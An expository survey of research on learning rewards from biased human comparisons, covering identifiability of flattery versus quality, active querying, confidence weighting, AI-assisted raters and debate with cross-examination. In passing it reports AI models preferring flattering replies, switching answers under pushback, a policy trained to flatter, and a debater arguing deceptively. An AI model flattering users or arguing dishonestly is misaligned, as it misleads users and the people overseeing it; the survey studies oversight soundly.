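No rater model will be exactly right, so a developer needs to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first consider choices from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. They prove that, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

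However, the construction is contrived. The probability distribution over this person's actions has sharp peaks at exactly the recorded actions, so the person almost never does anything slightly different. A rater who compares two responses has only two possible actions, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to comparisons.

Their second result gives a guarantee when behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. If $\theta$ is the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then on average

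$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{true behaviour} \,\|\, \text{assumed behaviour}).$$

The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward, with $c$ measuring how strongly it curves. Roughly, once increasing a reward has made an action less attractive, increasing it further must not reverse this. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but report that many natural biases satisfy it. In their experiments with grids and a moon-landing game, including one with real players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

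The Bradley–Terry formula meets the condition as long as the log-odds are bounded. If they lie between −2 and 2, $c$ is about 0.105. On the pay-rise question, a model that ignores flattery differs from the rater's behaviour by 0.24 nats, so the guarantee limits the error in the quality difference to 2.1. The actual error is 1.4, because the developer infers −0.4 instead of 1.0. If the developer includes flattery but sets its effect at 1.2 instead of 1.4, the limit falls to 0.30 and the actual error to 0.2. In this example, a rough correction is much better than none and is enough to rank the correct reply first again.

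The guarantee assumes that perfect knowledge of the rater would be enough to determine the reward. It covers only the reward, not the behaviour of a policy trained on it. Hong and colleagues leave policies out because some environments greatly amplify small errors in a reward. The limit also depends on the model's average error over the recorded choices. If flattery appears in only 1% of the pairs that raters judge, a model that gets flattery wrong can still have a very small average error, and a policy trained on the resulting reward may flatter most of the time.

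## Why comparisons alone cannot separate bias from quality, and which questions can

On the pay-rise question, a developer can tell that raters are biased because anyone can check the sum. Suppose nobody has checked it, and the developer knows only that raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.4. One possibility, the *quality explanation*, is that the agreeing reply is better by 0.4 and the compliment makes no difference. Another, the *bias explanation*, is that the agreeing reply is worse by 1.0 but the compliment raises its appeal to raters by 1.4. Since −1.0 + 1.4 is also 0.4, both explanations predict the same 60–40 split, and collecting more votes won't help the developer choose between them.

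After each vote, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of that vote's probabilities under them. Here the ratio is always 1, so a developer who at first thinks the explanations equally likely will still think so after a million votes. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine it. The total of 0.4 is identifiable from comparisons, but how much of it comes from quality and how much from flattery is not.

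### More replies, more raters

Comparing more replies doesn't help separate bias from quality. In the Bradley–Terry model with a cue term, the log-odds of choosing A over B are $q_A - q_B + w(f_A - f_B)$. If we replace $w$ with any other value $w'$ and add $w - w'$ to the quality of every reply that contains the cue, all the log-odds stay the same. In the running example, setting $w' = 0$ raises the estimated quality of every flattering reply by 1.4, and the resulting model fits every comparison as well as the true model does.

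Adding more annotators helps only a little. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training a policy directly on comparisons, splits each annotator's bias into a part shared by all annotators and a personal deviation from it. The shared part depends only on the prompt and the response, so the policy can learn it as if it were quality. No policy can learn the deviations, because they depend on who gave the label, which is not an input to the policy.

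A developer can therefore learn from disagreements how much more one rater likes flattery than another, but not how much either likes it. Suppose one rater chooses the flattering reply 60% of the time and another chooses it 27% of the time. Their log-odds are 0.4 and −1.0, so flattery is worth 1.4 more in log-odds to the first rater. The first may like flattery and the second may be indifferent to it, or the first may be indifferent and the second may dislike it.

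Xing proves a more general result for the attention model, in which the log-odds equal a default plus attention times the quality difference. For any qualities and attention levels, we can reproduce the votes exactly by setting each default to the observed log-odds minus attention times the quality difference. The table gives four explanations of the same 60–40 split.

| Quality of agreeing reply minus correcting reply | Attention | Default in favour of agreeing reply | Log-odds |
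|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| −1.0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| +8.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 |
| −8.0 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the agreeing reply has a severe fault that raters hardly notice, so a mild liking for compliments is enough to make them prefer it.

If the developer could rule out defaults, the majority would favour the better reply in each pair, though the developer still wouldn't know how much better it was. But a taste for flattery is a default, so a developer worried about flattery can't rule defaults out. Xing concludes that a larger reward model, more votes or a Bayesian prior cannot recover true quality from such data. With a prior, the developer would still reach an answer, but the choice between explanations that fit the votes equally well would depend only on the prior.

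The proof allows a lot of variation, since every pair can have its own attention and its own default. A developer could reasonably make the stricter assumption that a compliment has the same effect wherever it appears. By the argument about $w$ and $w'$, comparisons still can't separate bias from quality under that assumption while the quality of each reply is free to vary.

### Unlimited data about behaviour

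Observing raters in many other situations would not by itself separate bias from quality. In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered the extreme case, in which we have a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations and unlimited computing power to analyse it. He called using this table to work out what the person wants the "easy goal inference problem", and argued that it was still far from solved. A perfect model of the person reproduces their mistakes along with everything else, so we cannot use predictive accuracy to decide which choices to copy and which to correct. For that we need a model of the person's errors, and Christiano doubted that this would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

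His argument applies when an AI should do better than the people it learns from, since an AI that only had to imitate them could copy their mistakes too. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they work in broad ones, such as designing a city or running a company.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state this worry formally and prove it. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the person's behaviour $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$. Such a planner exists for every reward function, because we can choose one that produces $\pi$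 no matter what the reward is.

An AI that acts on the wrong reward function may do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible. Observing the person in more environments doesn't remove this problem, although it would if the person were perfectly rational.

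### Why the simpler explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this fails here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any planner and reward together determine the person's behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

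- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always fails.

A sensible account of the person needs to be longer because it must specify which actions were mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. A preference for short programs therefore favours the absurd accounts. It also cannot distinguish a sensible account from one in which the person wants the opposite and plans against those wants, because reversing both the wants and the planning leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

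Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language specifically to make the sensible account the shortest. They argue only that no reasonable language would do this, and what makes a language reasonable is an open question.

The same thing happens on a small scale in the running example. The quality explanation needs one number, 0.4, while the bias explanation needs two and fits no better. Any standard method that penalises extra parameters would choose the quality explanation, so the developer would train the policy to flatter.

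Fitting a model can favour the wrong explanation even when the data distinguish it from the right one. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, and a model with the right goal but a small error elsewhere could do worse. The same can happen when modelling a rater if few of the compared pairs involve flattery.

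### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge each other irrational all the time and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They argue that an AI needs some built in, because observation cannot supply them, but they do not conclude that nobody can know what people want.

In practice, a few trusted judgements help a lot. Once someone works out that the two pay rises come to 21%, the developer knows that the agreeing reply is worse, so the compliment must be worth more than 0.4. To measure how much more, the developer can have raters compare the two replies without the compliment. If 73% choose the correct one, it is better by 1.0, and the compliment is worth 1.4. The developer then has to assume that the compliment has the same effect on questions whose answers nobody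 knows, much as Shah and colleagues had to assume that a person's bias is the same in every task.

I think the theorems sound more alarming than they should for a problem of this size. They allow for a rater who hates every reply they choose, which a developer can dismiss without further evidence. The difficulty is choosing between two sensible explanations, such as those in the running example, and this requires a much smaller assumption than a theory of human irrationality. Christiano's worry applies more strongly when the outputs are city plans or company strategies, because people don't agree on which judgements of those are mistakes.

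Keeping both explanations in the model helps even when a developer can't yet tell which is right. Steinhardt and Evans simulate an observer who watches Alice put off a tedious task that she has nine days to complete. One version of the observer assumes that she is rational apart from random slips, and after six days it is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. Another version allows that she may overvalue the present, as procrastinators do, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care. Alice finishes the task on the last day. The second version hadn't established what she wanted either, but its uncertainty would have been a reason to ask her.

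### Choosing a question by its predicted answers

To separate two explanations, a developer needs a question for which the explanations predict different answers. In the running example, the developer can show raters the same correct reply with and without a compliment. Raters will choose the complimented version 50% of the time if the compliment makes no difference, and about 80% of the time if it is worth 1.4.

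We can measure how useful a question is by its *information gain*, the amount by which its answer reduces uncertainty on average:

$$I = H(\text{explanation}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{explanation} \mid \text{answer})\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit when two explanations are equally likely and zero when one is certain. A developer who starts at even odds expects a rater to choose the complimented version 65% of the time, the average of 50% and 80%. That choice would raise the probability of the bias explanation from 50% to 62%, and the other choice would lower it to 29%. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.93 bits, so one question provides about 0.07 bits of information.

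Each answer provides very little evidence, but the evidence accumulates. If eight of ten raters choose the complimented version, the odds of the bias explanation against its rival increase by a factor of 6.9, and its probability rises to about 87%. If only five do, its probability falls to about 9%. Ten raters who were indifferent to compliments would still choose the complimented version eight or more times in about 5% of cases, so a careful developer would ask more than ten raters. If the bias explanation is true, it takes about 24 answers on average to raise its probability to 99%.

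The same calculation lets the developer compare possible questions. The percentages are the share of raters who would choose the reply in italics.

| Question | Quality explanation | Bias explanation | Information from one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreeing reply with compliment* or correct reply | 60% | 60% | 0 bits |
| *Correct reply with compliment* or correct reply | 50% | 80% | 0.07 bits |
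| *Correct reply* or agreeing reply without compliment | 40% | 73% | 0.08 bits |
| *Correct reply with compliment* or agreeing reply without it | 40% | 92% | 0.23 bits |

Moving the compliment to the correct reply is about three times as informative as the second question, because the explanations differ on both the quality of the replies and the effect of the compliment. The new votes can also be combined with the original ones to calculate the size of each effect, as with calibration items but without an answer key.

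This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann because the method relies on a normative assumption, that a compliment doesn't make a reply better. Someone who thought a compliment improved a reply by 1.4 would predict the same votes. For an assistant that answers questions about pay, most developers would readily assume that compliments don't improve replies, and that assumption is much easier to defend than a claim about which of two long answers is better.

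The method works only if the two versions differ only in the cue, and nobody can add or remove a fault they don't know about. Raters may also react differently to a compliment when it is the only difference between two replies, because it is then hard to miss. The result can also contradict the suspicion, as it did for flattery in the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) takes a similar approach to people with confirmation bias, who learn more from good news than from bad. Someone with this bias can behave just like an unbiased person whose rewards are on a different scale, so an observer who only watches cannot tell them apart. The paper proposes deliberately changing the rewards, borrowing techniques from research on attacks on learning systems, and watching how the person responds.

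### Letting a program choose the questions

When there are many cues and thousands of possible pairs, a developer can use a program that calculates the information gain of each question, asks the one with the highest gain, updates its estimates from the answer, and repeats. Researchers call this *active preference learning*, and much of the work on it comes from robotics.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot arm that has learned from a teacher's demonstrations how to carry things, such as a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Teachers can't attend to everything while demonstrating a task, so they may teach the robot to avoid the laptop but forget to teach it to keep away from the person. The usual method of questioning the teacher starts from what the robot inferred from the demonstrations, including false conclusions about features the teacher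 neglected, so it uses its first questions to correct those conclusions.

Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups before the robot asks any questions. The robot keeps what it learned about features that the person taught well. It discards what it learned about neglected features, treating all values as equally plausible, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have almost no weight. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the questions with the highest information gain are about them.

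They tested this on simulated people in 20 set-ups, each with one or two neglected features. On average, the robot earned 13.0% more reward than with the usual method after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. Simply ignoring irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding the misleading lessons.

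A developer with a large set of biased labels is in much the same position as this robot. A reward model trained on those labels already scores flattery as quality, and a program that starts from that model has to unlearn this first. It would do better to start with no assumption about the effect of flattery. The program must also have a separate term for bias. Without one, if 80% of raters answered the compliment question by choosing the complimented version, the program could infer that compliments improve replies.

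The robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 participants, who each answered ten questions per task under every combination of with or without these explanations and with or without the new starting beliefs. Each change significantly improved what the robot learned, and the two together worked better than either alone. Participants also found the questions easier with explanations. But the researchers had told the system which feature was neglected, and in the simulations, misidentifying that feature made the robot perform worse at first.

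Focusing people on one feature can also hide how they weigh it against others. In the simulations, a robot using the usual method eventually did worse with explanations than without them. From the simulated people's answers, it learned a lot about the neglected feature but nothing about how to weigh that feature against the others. One participant was likewise unsure how much to prioritise the feature. Raters told to look only at accuracy might similarly reveal how much they value it, but not how they would trade it against clarity.

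A program can choose the form of a question as well as its content. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let a simulated robot choose whether to ask for approval, a correction, a ranking or a demonstration, based on what each had taught it so far, how much effort each took and how likely the person was to respond. In four simulated tasks, the robot caused about as much unintended damage as with the best alternative method, or less. They assume that feedback is always accurate, so their results show how to save raters' time but not how to detect their biases.

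### Choosing which rater to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that asking the most reliable rater available can be a mistake, because occasional slips reveal how close two options are. In the Boltzmann model, a rater with consistency $\lambda = 20$ chooses the better reply over 99.9% of the time whether it is better by 0.4 or by 0.8, so their choices reveal almost nothing except which reply is better. A rater with $\lambda = 5$ chooses it 88% of the time when the difference is 0.4 and 98% when it is 0.8, so repeated answers also reveal the size of the difference.

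Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers with values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. For each of 100 questions, a program chose the teacher whose answer was expected to improve its estimates most. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the teachers' shared preferences more accurately than programs that always chose the most consistent teacher or chose at random. The first program started with consistent teachers, whose answers quickly showed which features were good or bad, then moved to less consistent ones to estimate how much each feature mattered.

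The slips in this simulation are random, and the program is given each teacher's error rate. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic bias. If every rater adds 1.4 for a compliment, a program that chooses raters by consistency will learn the wrong score faster. To avoid this, it would need a rater with a known response to flattery. For example, the votes of a rater known to be immune to compliments, on the original pair, would distinguish the two explanations, because one predicts 60% for the agreeing reply and the other predicts 27%.

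### Choices under uncertainty

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that even people who never slip reveal more about how much they value things when they don't know which choice is right. Everyone would release a traveller who tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test, so that decision doesn't reveal how they weigh freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities will decide differently.

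Their main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and $1-c$ the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$. A doctor who treats at 20% or above therefore regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

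An observer who knows the probabilities can find $c$ by looking for the point where the doctor's decisions change. To estimate it within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, the observer needs no more than

$$m = \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ is the density of cases near the threshold. If probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough, because any threshold between 0 and 1 fits them all.

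Laidlaw and Russell extend this to some systematic errors. For example, a hurried doctor might consider only blood pressure and heart rate but make the best possible use of them. If the observer knows which information the doctor ignores, the formula is essentially the same. If the observer must also infer this, the number of decisions needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the possible ways of ignoring information must satisfy a further technical condition. The theory still assumes that people minimise expected loss within their limits, and Laidlaw and Russell note that human decisions may not follow that rule.

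They also suggest estimating the threshold separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, to see whether a doctor treats them differently. A developer could do the same for cues such as tone. For instance, raters could see an answer with a stated chance of being right, then choose whether to send it or tell the user that the assistant doesn't know. If they send assertive answers when the chance is at least 60%, but cautious answers only when it is at least 80%, tone has shifted their threshold by 20 percentage points. The stated chances would have to be accurate, so this method also needs some trusted information.

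### Unnoticed differences and response times

Xing shows that raters' answers can be evenly split and contain no information about quality. This happens when raters pay no attention to a difference and have no default, so they choose at random. At low attention, the information in one vote is proportional to the square of attention. Laidlaw and Russell's result might suggest that the best questions are those on which raters are evenly divided, but a program that looks for even splits may keep asking about faults that raters can't see.

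Xing also argues that choosing questions well cannot replace attention that raters do not pay. The proof covers any method of choosing questions, including one that adapts to every previous answer. If one of $M$ equally likely reward functions is correct and vote $t$ can provide at most $d_t$ nats of evidence between any two of them, the chance of picking the wrong one is at least

$$1 - \frac{\sum_t d_t + \log 2}{\log M}.$$

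Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and no two replies differ in quality by more than 2.0. For a 90% chance of finding the right candidate, the votes must provide at least 5.5 nats in total. At full attention ($a = 1$), each vote provides at most 1.5 nats, so at least four votes are needed, though a real program would need more. At $a = 0.05$, each vote provides at most 0.005 nats, so at least 1,100 votes are needed, however the questions are chosen.

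This objection doesn't apply to the compliment question, because inattentive raters still respond to flattery. The question measures their default, which a developer can then subtract. But subtracting it doesn't reveal a security hole that raters never noticed. To reveal the hole, a developer has to make raters more attentive, either by choosing pairs in which the difference is easier to see or by helping raters judge. Merker and colleagues gave participants explanations, which are a simple form of such help but work only for features that people can see once they look.

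Response times can at least suggest where attention is low. In the two-bar experiment that Xing re-analysed, a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target angle but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, about 350 times as much as the choice. Telling four equally likely sizes apart takes 2 bits, so a developer would still need response times from many raters to learn much about one pair.

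Response times are less clearly useful for flattery. Both explanations of the pay-rise votes give the agreeing reply an overall lead of 0.4, so if response times depend only on that lead, they will be the same under both. They would separate the explanations only if raters slowed down when they liked the compliment but noticed the wrong figure, and the experiment with the bars had no such conflict to measure.

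## Asking raters questions that improve their judgement

A developer can also reduce bias before collecting labels, by asking raters a different question. When raters say which reply they prefer on the pay-rise question, they give a weight of 1.0 to the correct figure and 1.4 to the compliment, so only 40% choose the correct reply. Suppose, again for illustration, that asking only about accuracy halves the compliment's weight to 0.7. Then 57% choose the correct reply. If raters also work out the sum more often, so that the correct figure's weight rises to 2.0, the share increases to 79%. Once most raters choose correctly, taking a majority vote makes the labels better instead of worse.

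To test whether a new wording has this effect, a developer can have raters judge calibration items, giving a random half of them the old wording and the rest the new one. About 130 judgements with each wording would detect a rise from 40% to 57% four times out of five. AISI suggests several changes to study as open questions, such as asking raters how confident they are, allowing more time or discussion, letting raters question the model, and giving them help from other AI systems. Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments on people can settle such questions.

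### Separate questions about accuracy, sources and tone

When raters give one overall preference, each of them decides how much accuracy matters. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered raters' overall scores much less than refusals did. The developer can instead ask separate questions, such as whether each factual claim is right, whether a source supports it and whether the tone suits the user, and then decide how much each answer counts towards the score. If raters judge each question separately, a compliment to the user earns credit only for tone.

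However, the workers in that research let a general impression affect their answers to specific questions, and someone who enjoyed the compliment may likewise tick "accurate". A narrower question leaves less room for this. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people about one sentence at a time from responses by Google's Gemini models. The raters could search the web, and they labelled each sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. In the first round, 475 crowd workers judged 1,918 sentences, for which more careful raters had supplied an answer key. Even with this narrow question, the workers were right only 75.1% of the time. No group gave an overall preference instead, so we cannot tell how much the narrow question helped.

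A developer can check raters' answers to questions about sources. If a rater pastes in a quotation and the address of the page it came from, a program can confirm that the page contains those words. But the quotation may be irrelevant, or the page unreliable. Jain and colleagues counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", so their results don't show how well raters distinguish a false claim from one that merely lacks a source.

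### Reasons and checks

Wu tested how far raters' explanations of their choices can be trusted. Such explanations seem an obvious way to find out whether a compliment influenced a rater's preference. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After four of these choices, Wu used the next page to show workers the response they had *rejected*, under a heading that identified it as their selection, and asked them to explain why it was better.

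Participants pointed out the mistake in only 18 of the 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps. Wu found that explanations that didn't mention a swap were about as long as those the same participants gave when the page showed their real choice, and took about as long to write.

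One participant had chosen a response that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Of the 200 explanations, 21% drew on the rejected response, as this one did, 34.5% gave reasons that fitted the response the participant had actually chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Wu sorted the explanations with AI models and then checked the results by hand.

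The experiment shows that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the choice. A rater won over by a compliment may sincerely say that the reply was clear. The experiment does not establish Wu's broader conclusion that people partly construct their preferences while answering, which would make the labels themselves unstable. The original choices were the participants' own, and in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the responses afterwards. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, so many of them may have had no strong preference to defend.

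Asking what the rater checked and found is safer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, collected such accounts from 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each option was right before seeing an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, again after seeing it, and a final time after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

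Many participants wrote that they had found nothing in their research against the AI's answer, and they took this as a reason to believe it. A developer who reads this learns that the rater found no direct evidence either way, and can give the judgement less weight. Every participant was asked to explain their judgement, so the study doesn't show whether asking for an explanation makes people more accurate.

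Asking for the rater's own answer first, as Recchia and colleagues did, also helps to distinguish ignorance from bias. A rater who says that two 10% rises make 20% doesn't know the answer. If a rater says 21% and then chooses the flattering reply, something other than ignorance must be the cause, such as the compliment.

### Confidence

Suppose that raters' stated confidence is accurate, so that they are right 75% of the time when they say they are 75% sure, and that they make their mistakes independently. Then a vote given with confidence $c$ multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen reply by $c/(1-c)$, and the best way to combine votes is to add up the weights

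$$\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A vote at 60% has a weight of 0.41, and a vote at 90% has a weight of 2.20, more than five votes at 60% put together.

Whether this helps on the pay-rise question depends on who is confident. Suppose six of ten raters choose the flattering reply and four choose the correct one. If the six are 60% sure and the four, who worked out the sum, are 75% sure, the weights add up to 2.4 for the flattering reply and 4.4 for the correct one, so the correct reply wins. But if the compliment makes the six 80% sure, their total is 8.3 and the flattering reply wins by more than it did in the simple vote.

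The second case is a realistic worry. Recchia and colleagues' participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer after doing research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, by about 0.7 in log-odds, so it did contain some information about whether the AI was right. No group waited 20 minutes without doing research, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the research.

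AISI suggests using confidence to give less weight to a rater's unsure choices, or to raters whose confidence is often misplaced. Either would need calibration items. A developer can group these items by stated confidence and check that accuracy rises with confidence. It is important to check items with a flattering wrong reply separately, because raters may judge their own reliability well on other items but not on these.

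Jain and colleagues improved accuracy by using an AI's confidence rather than the raters'. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of all sentences. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of runs agreed, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 80.6% for the raters' votes alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

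This works only if the AI judge is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. If it were confidently wrong about flattering replies, the developer would accept its verdicts and no person would review those replies.

### More time and discussion

If raters spend twice as long on each pair of responses, the developer can afford only half as many labels. In Xing's attention model, the number of labels needed to identify the better response is inversely proportional to the square of raters' attention, so the extra time is worth paying for if it raises attention by more than about 41%. It is worth more when a cue favours the worse response, because greater attention may change the majority's choice from the worse response to the better one.

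Two experiments give some idea of what extra time achieves, but neither isolates its effect. In Jain and colleagues' first round, raters got through about 25 sentences an hour. In a later round, raters from the same pool got through about 13 an hour, averaged over groups with and without AI help, and unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. They had also had more practice by then, to which Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement.

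In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the odds that participants gave to the correct answer roughly doubled during the 20 minutes of research. They ended up right 74% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting every AI answer. But accepting every answer would be useless for training, however accurate the AI was, because the labels wouldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

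Discussion could help when one rater can demonstrate the correct answer to the others. Suppose three raters discuss the pay-rise question, and each independently had a 40% chance of choosing the correct reply beforehand. If the group follows its majority, it is right 35% of the time. But if anyone who chose correctly can convince the others by writing out the sum, the group is right whenever at least one member was, which is 78% of the time. On questions without such a demonstration, the most confident member may persuade the others instead, and the discussion could spread a bias to raters who didn't have it.

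AISI cites earlier research in which discussion greatly improved the accuracy of groups, but leaves open whether it would improve the labels used to train AI. A trial would need to compare discussion with a simple vote among the same number of people, since voting is cheaper and already helps. In Jain and colleagues' first round, voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

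### Help from an AI assistant

An AI assistant can do part of the checking, but raters then have to decide how much to trust it. Bridgers (2024) describes two mistakes they can make in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about this research at Google DeepMind. Raters can trust the assistant too much, and do worse than they would alone whenever it is mistaken, or trust it too little and ignore it when it is right. AISI's agenda cites an account of the same programme by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, and the programme's results appeared in 2025.

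The researchers divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The table shows individual accuracy for some of the groups on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest.

| Help shown to raters | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No reliable change | No reliable change |
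| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Reliably worse than no help |
| Two full cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Showing raters quotations without a verdict was the only form of help that improved their accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. Raters still had to judge for themselves, and a passage the AI found could be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Presenting a case for each side may have failed because it contained twice as much text as any other form of help and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides.

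Overall accuracy was 73.3% with quotations and 69.3% without help. But the unaided group's two figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 67% if every sentence counts equally. The published numbers are therefore slightly inconsistent, and the gain from quotations could be between four and six points.

In a follow-up, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw quotations and combined their majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the sentences it was surer about. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the earlier combination, which used unaided raters. However, people who had taken part before could join the follow-up, so practice may explain some of the improvement. When the researchers tested the workers again later, quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made raters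 less accurate than having no help. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether the help still works.

An assistant may also share the rater's bias, or adopt it. The commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering responses much more often than people did, so they would be poor at helping raters detect flattery. Wu had 13 AI models choose between pairs of responses, then told each model that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. An assistant that a rater can argue with may therefore come to agree with the rater's first impression. To prevent this, a developer can have the assistant write its report before it sees the rater's opinion.

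### Questioning the model

Raters could also question the model whose answer they are judging. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined 399 of those attempts, all on questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none.

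This is only a correlation, and people may have asked more about harder questions. Still, it fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know and accept the model's answer when they don't. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects an error in the model's reasoning. But it stops providing oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything. On another task, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no reliable difference.

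Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 192 people could question GPT-3.5 freely before answering. These people were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who also read the model's arguments for each possible answer were right 73% of the time, which is not reliably different from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which human judges using a more elaborate method with a leading AI model did better than simply consulting the model.

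Free questioning fails partly because language is ambiguous. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues studied at OpenAI in 2019. One expert defended the right answer to a physics problem and another defended a wrong one, before a judge who didn't know the subject. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In one problem, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The argument uses "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one step and the ice together with the air in another. When challenged on either step, the debater could choose the meaning that made that step true.

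Their remedy is *cross-examination*. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which step is now under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater can reply that the total displacement need not increase. If it says that the air is included, the honest debater can point out that the air escapes and does not sink. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

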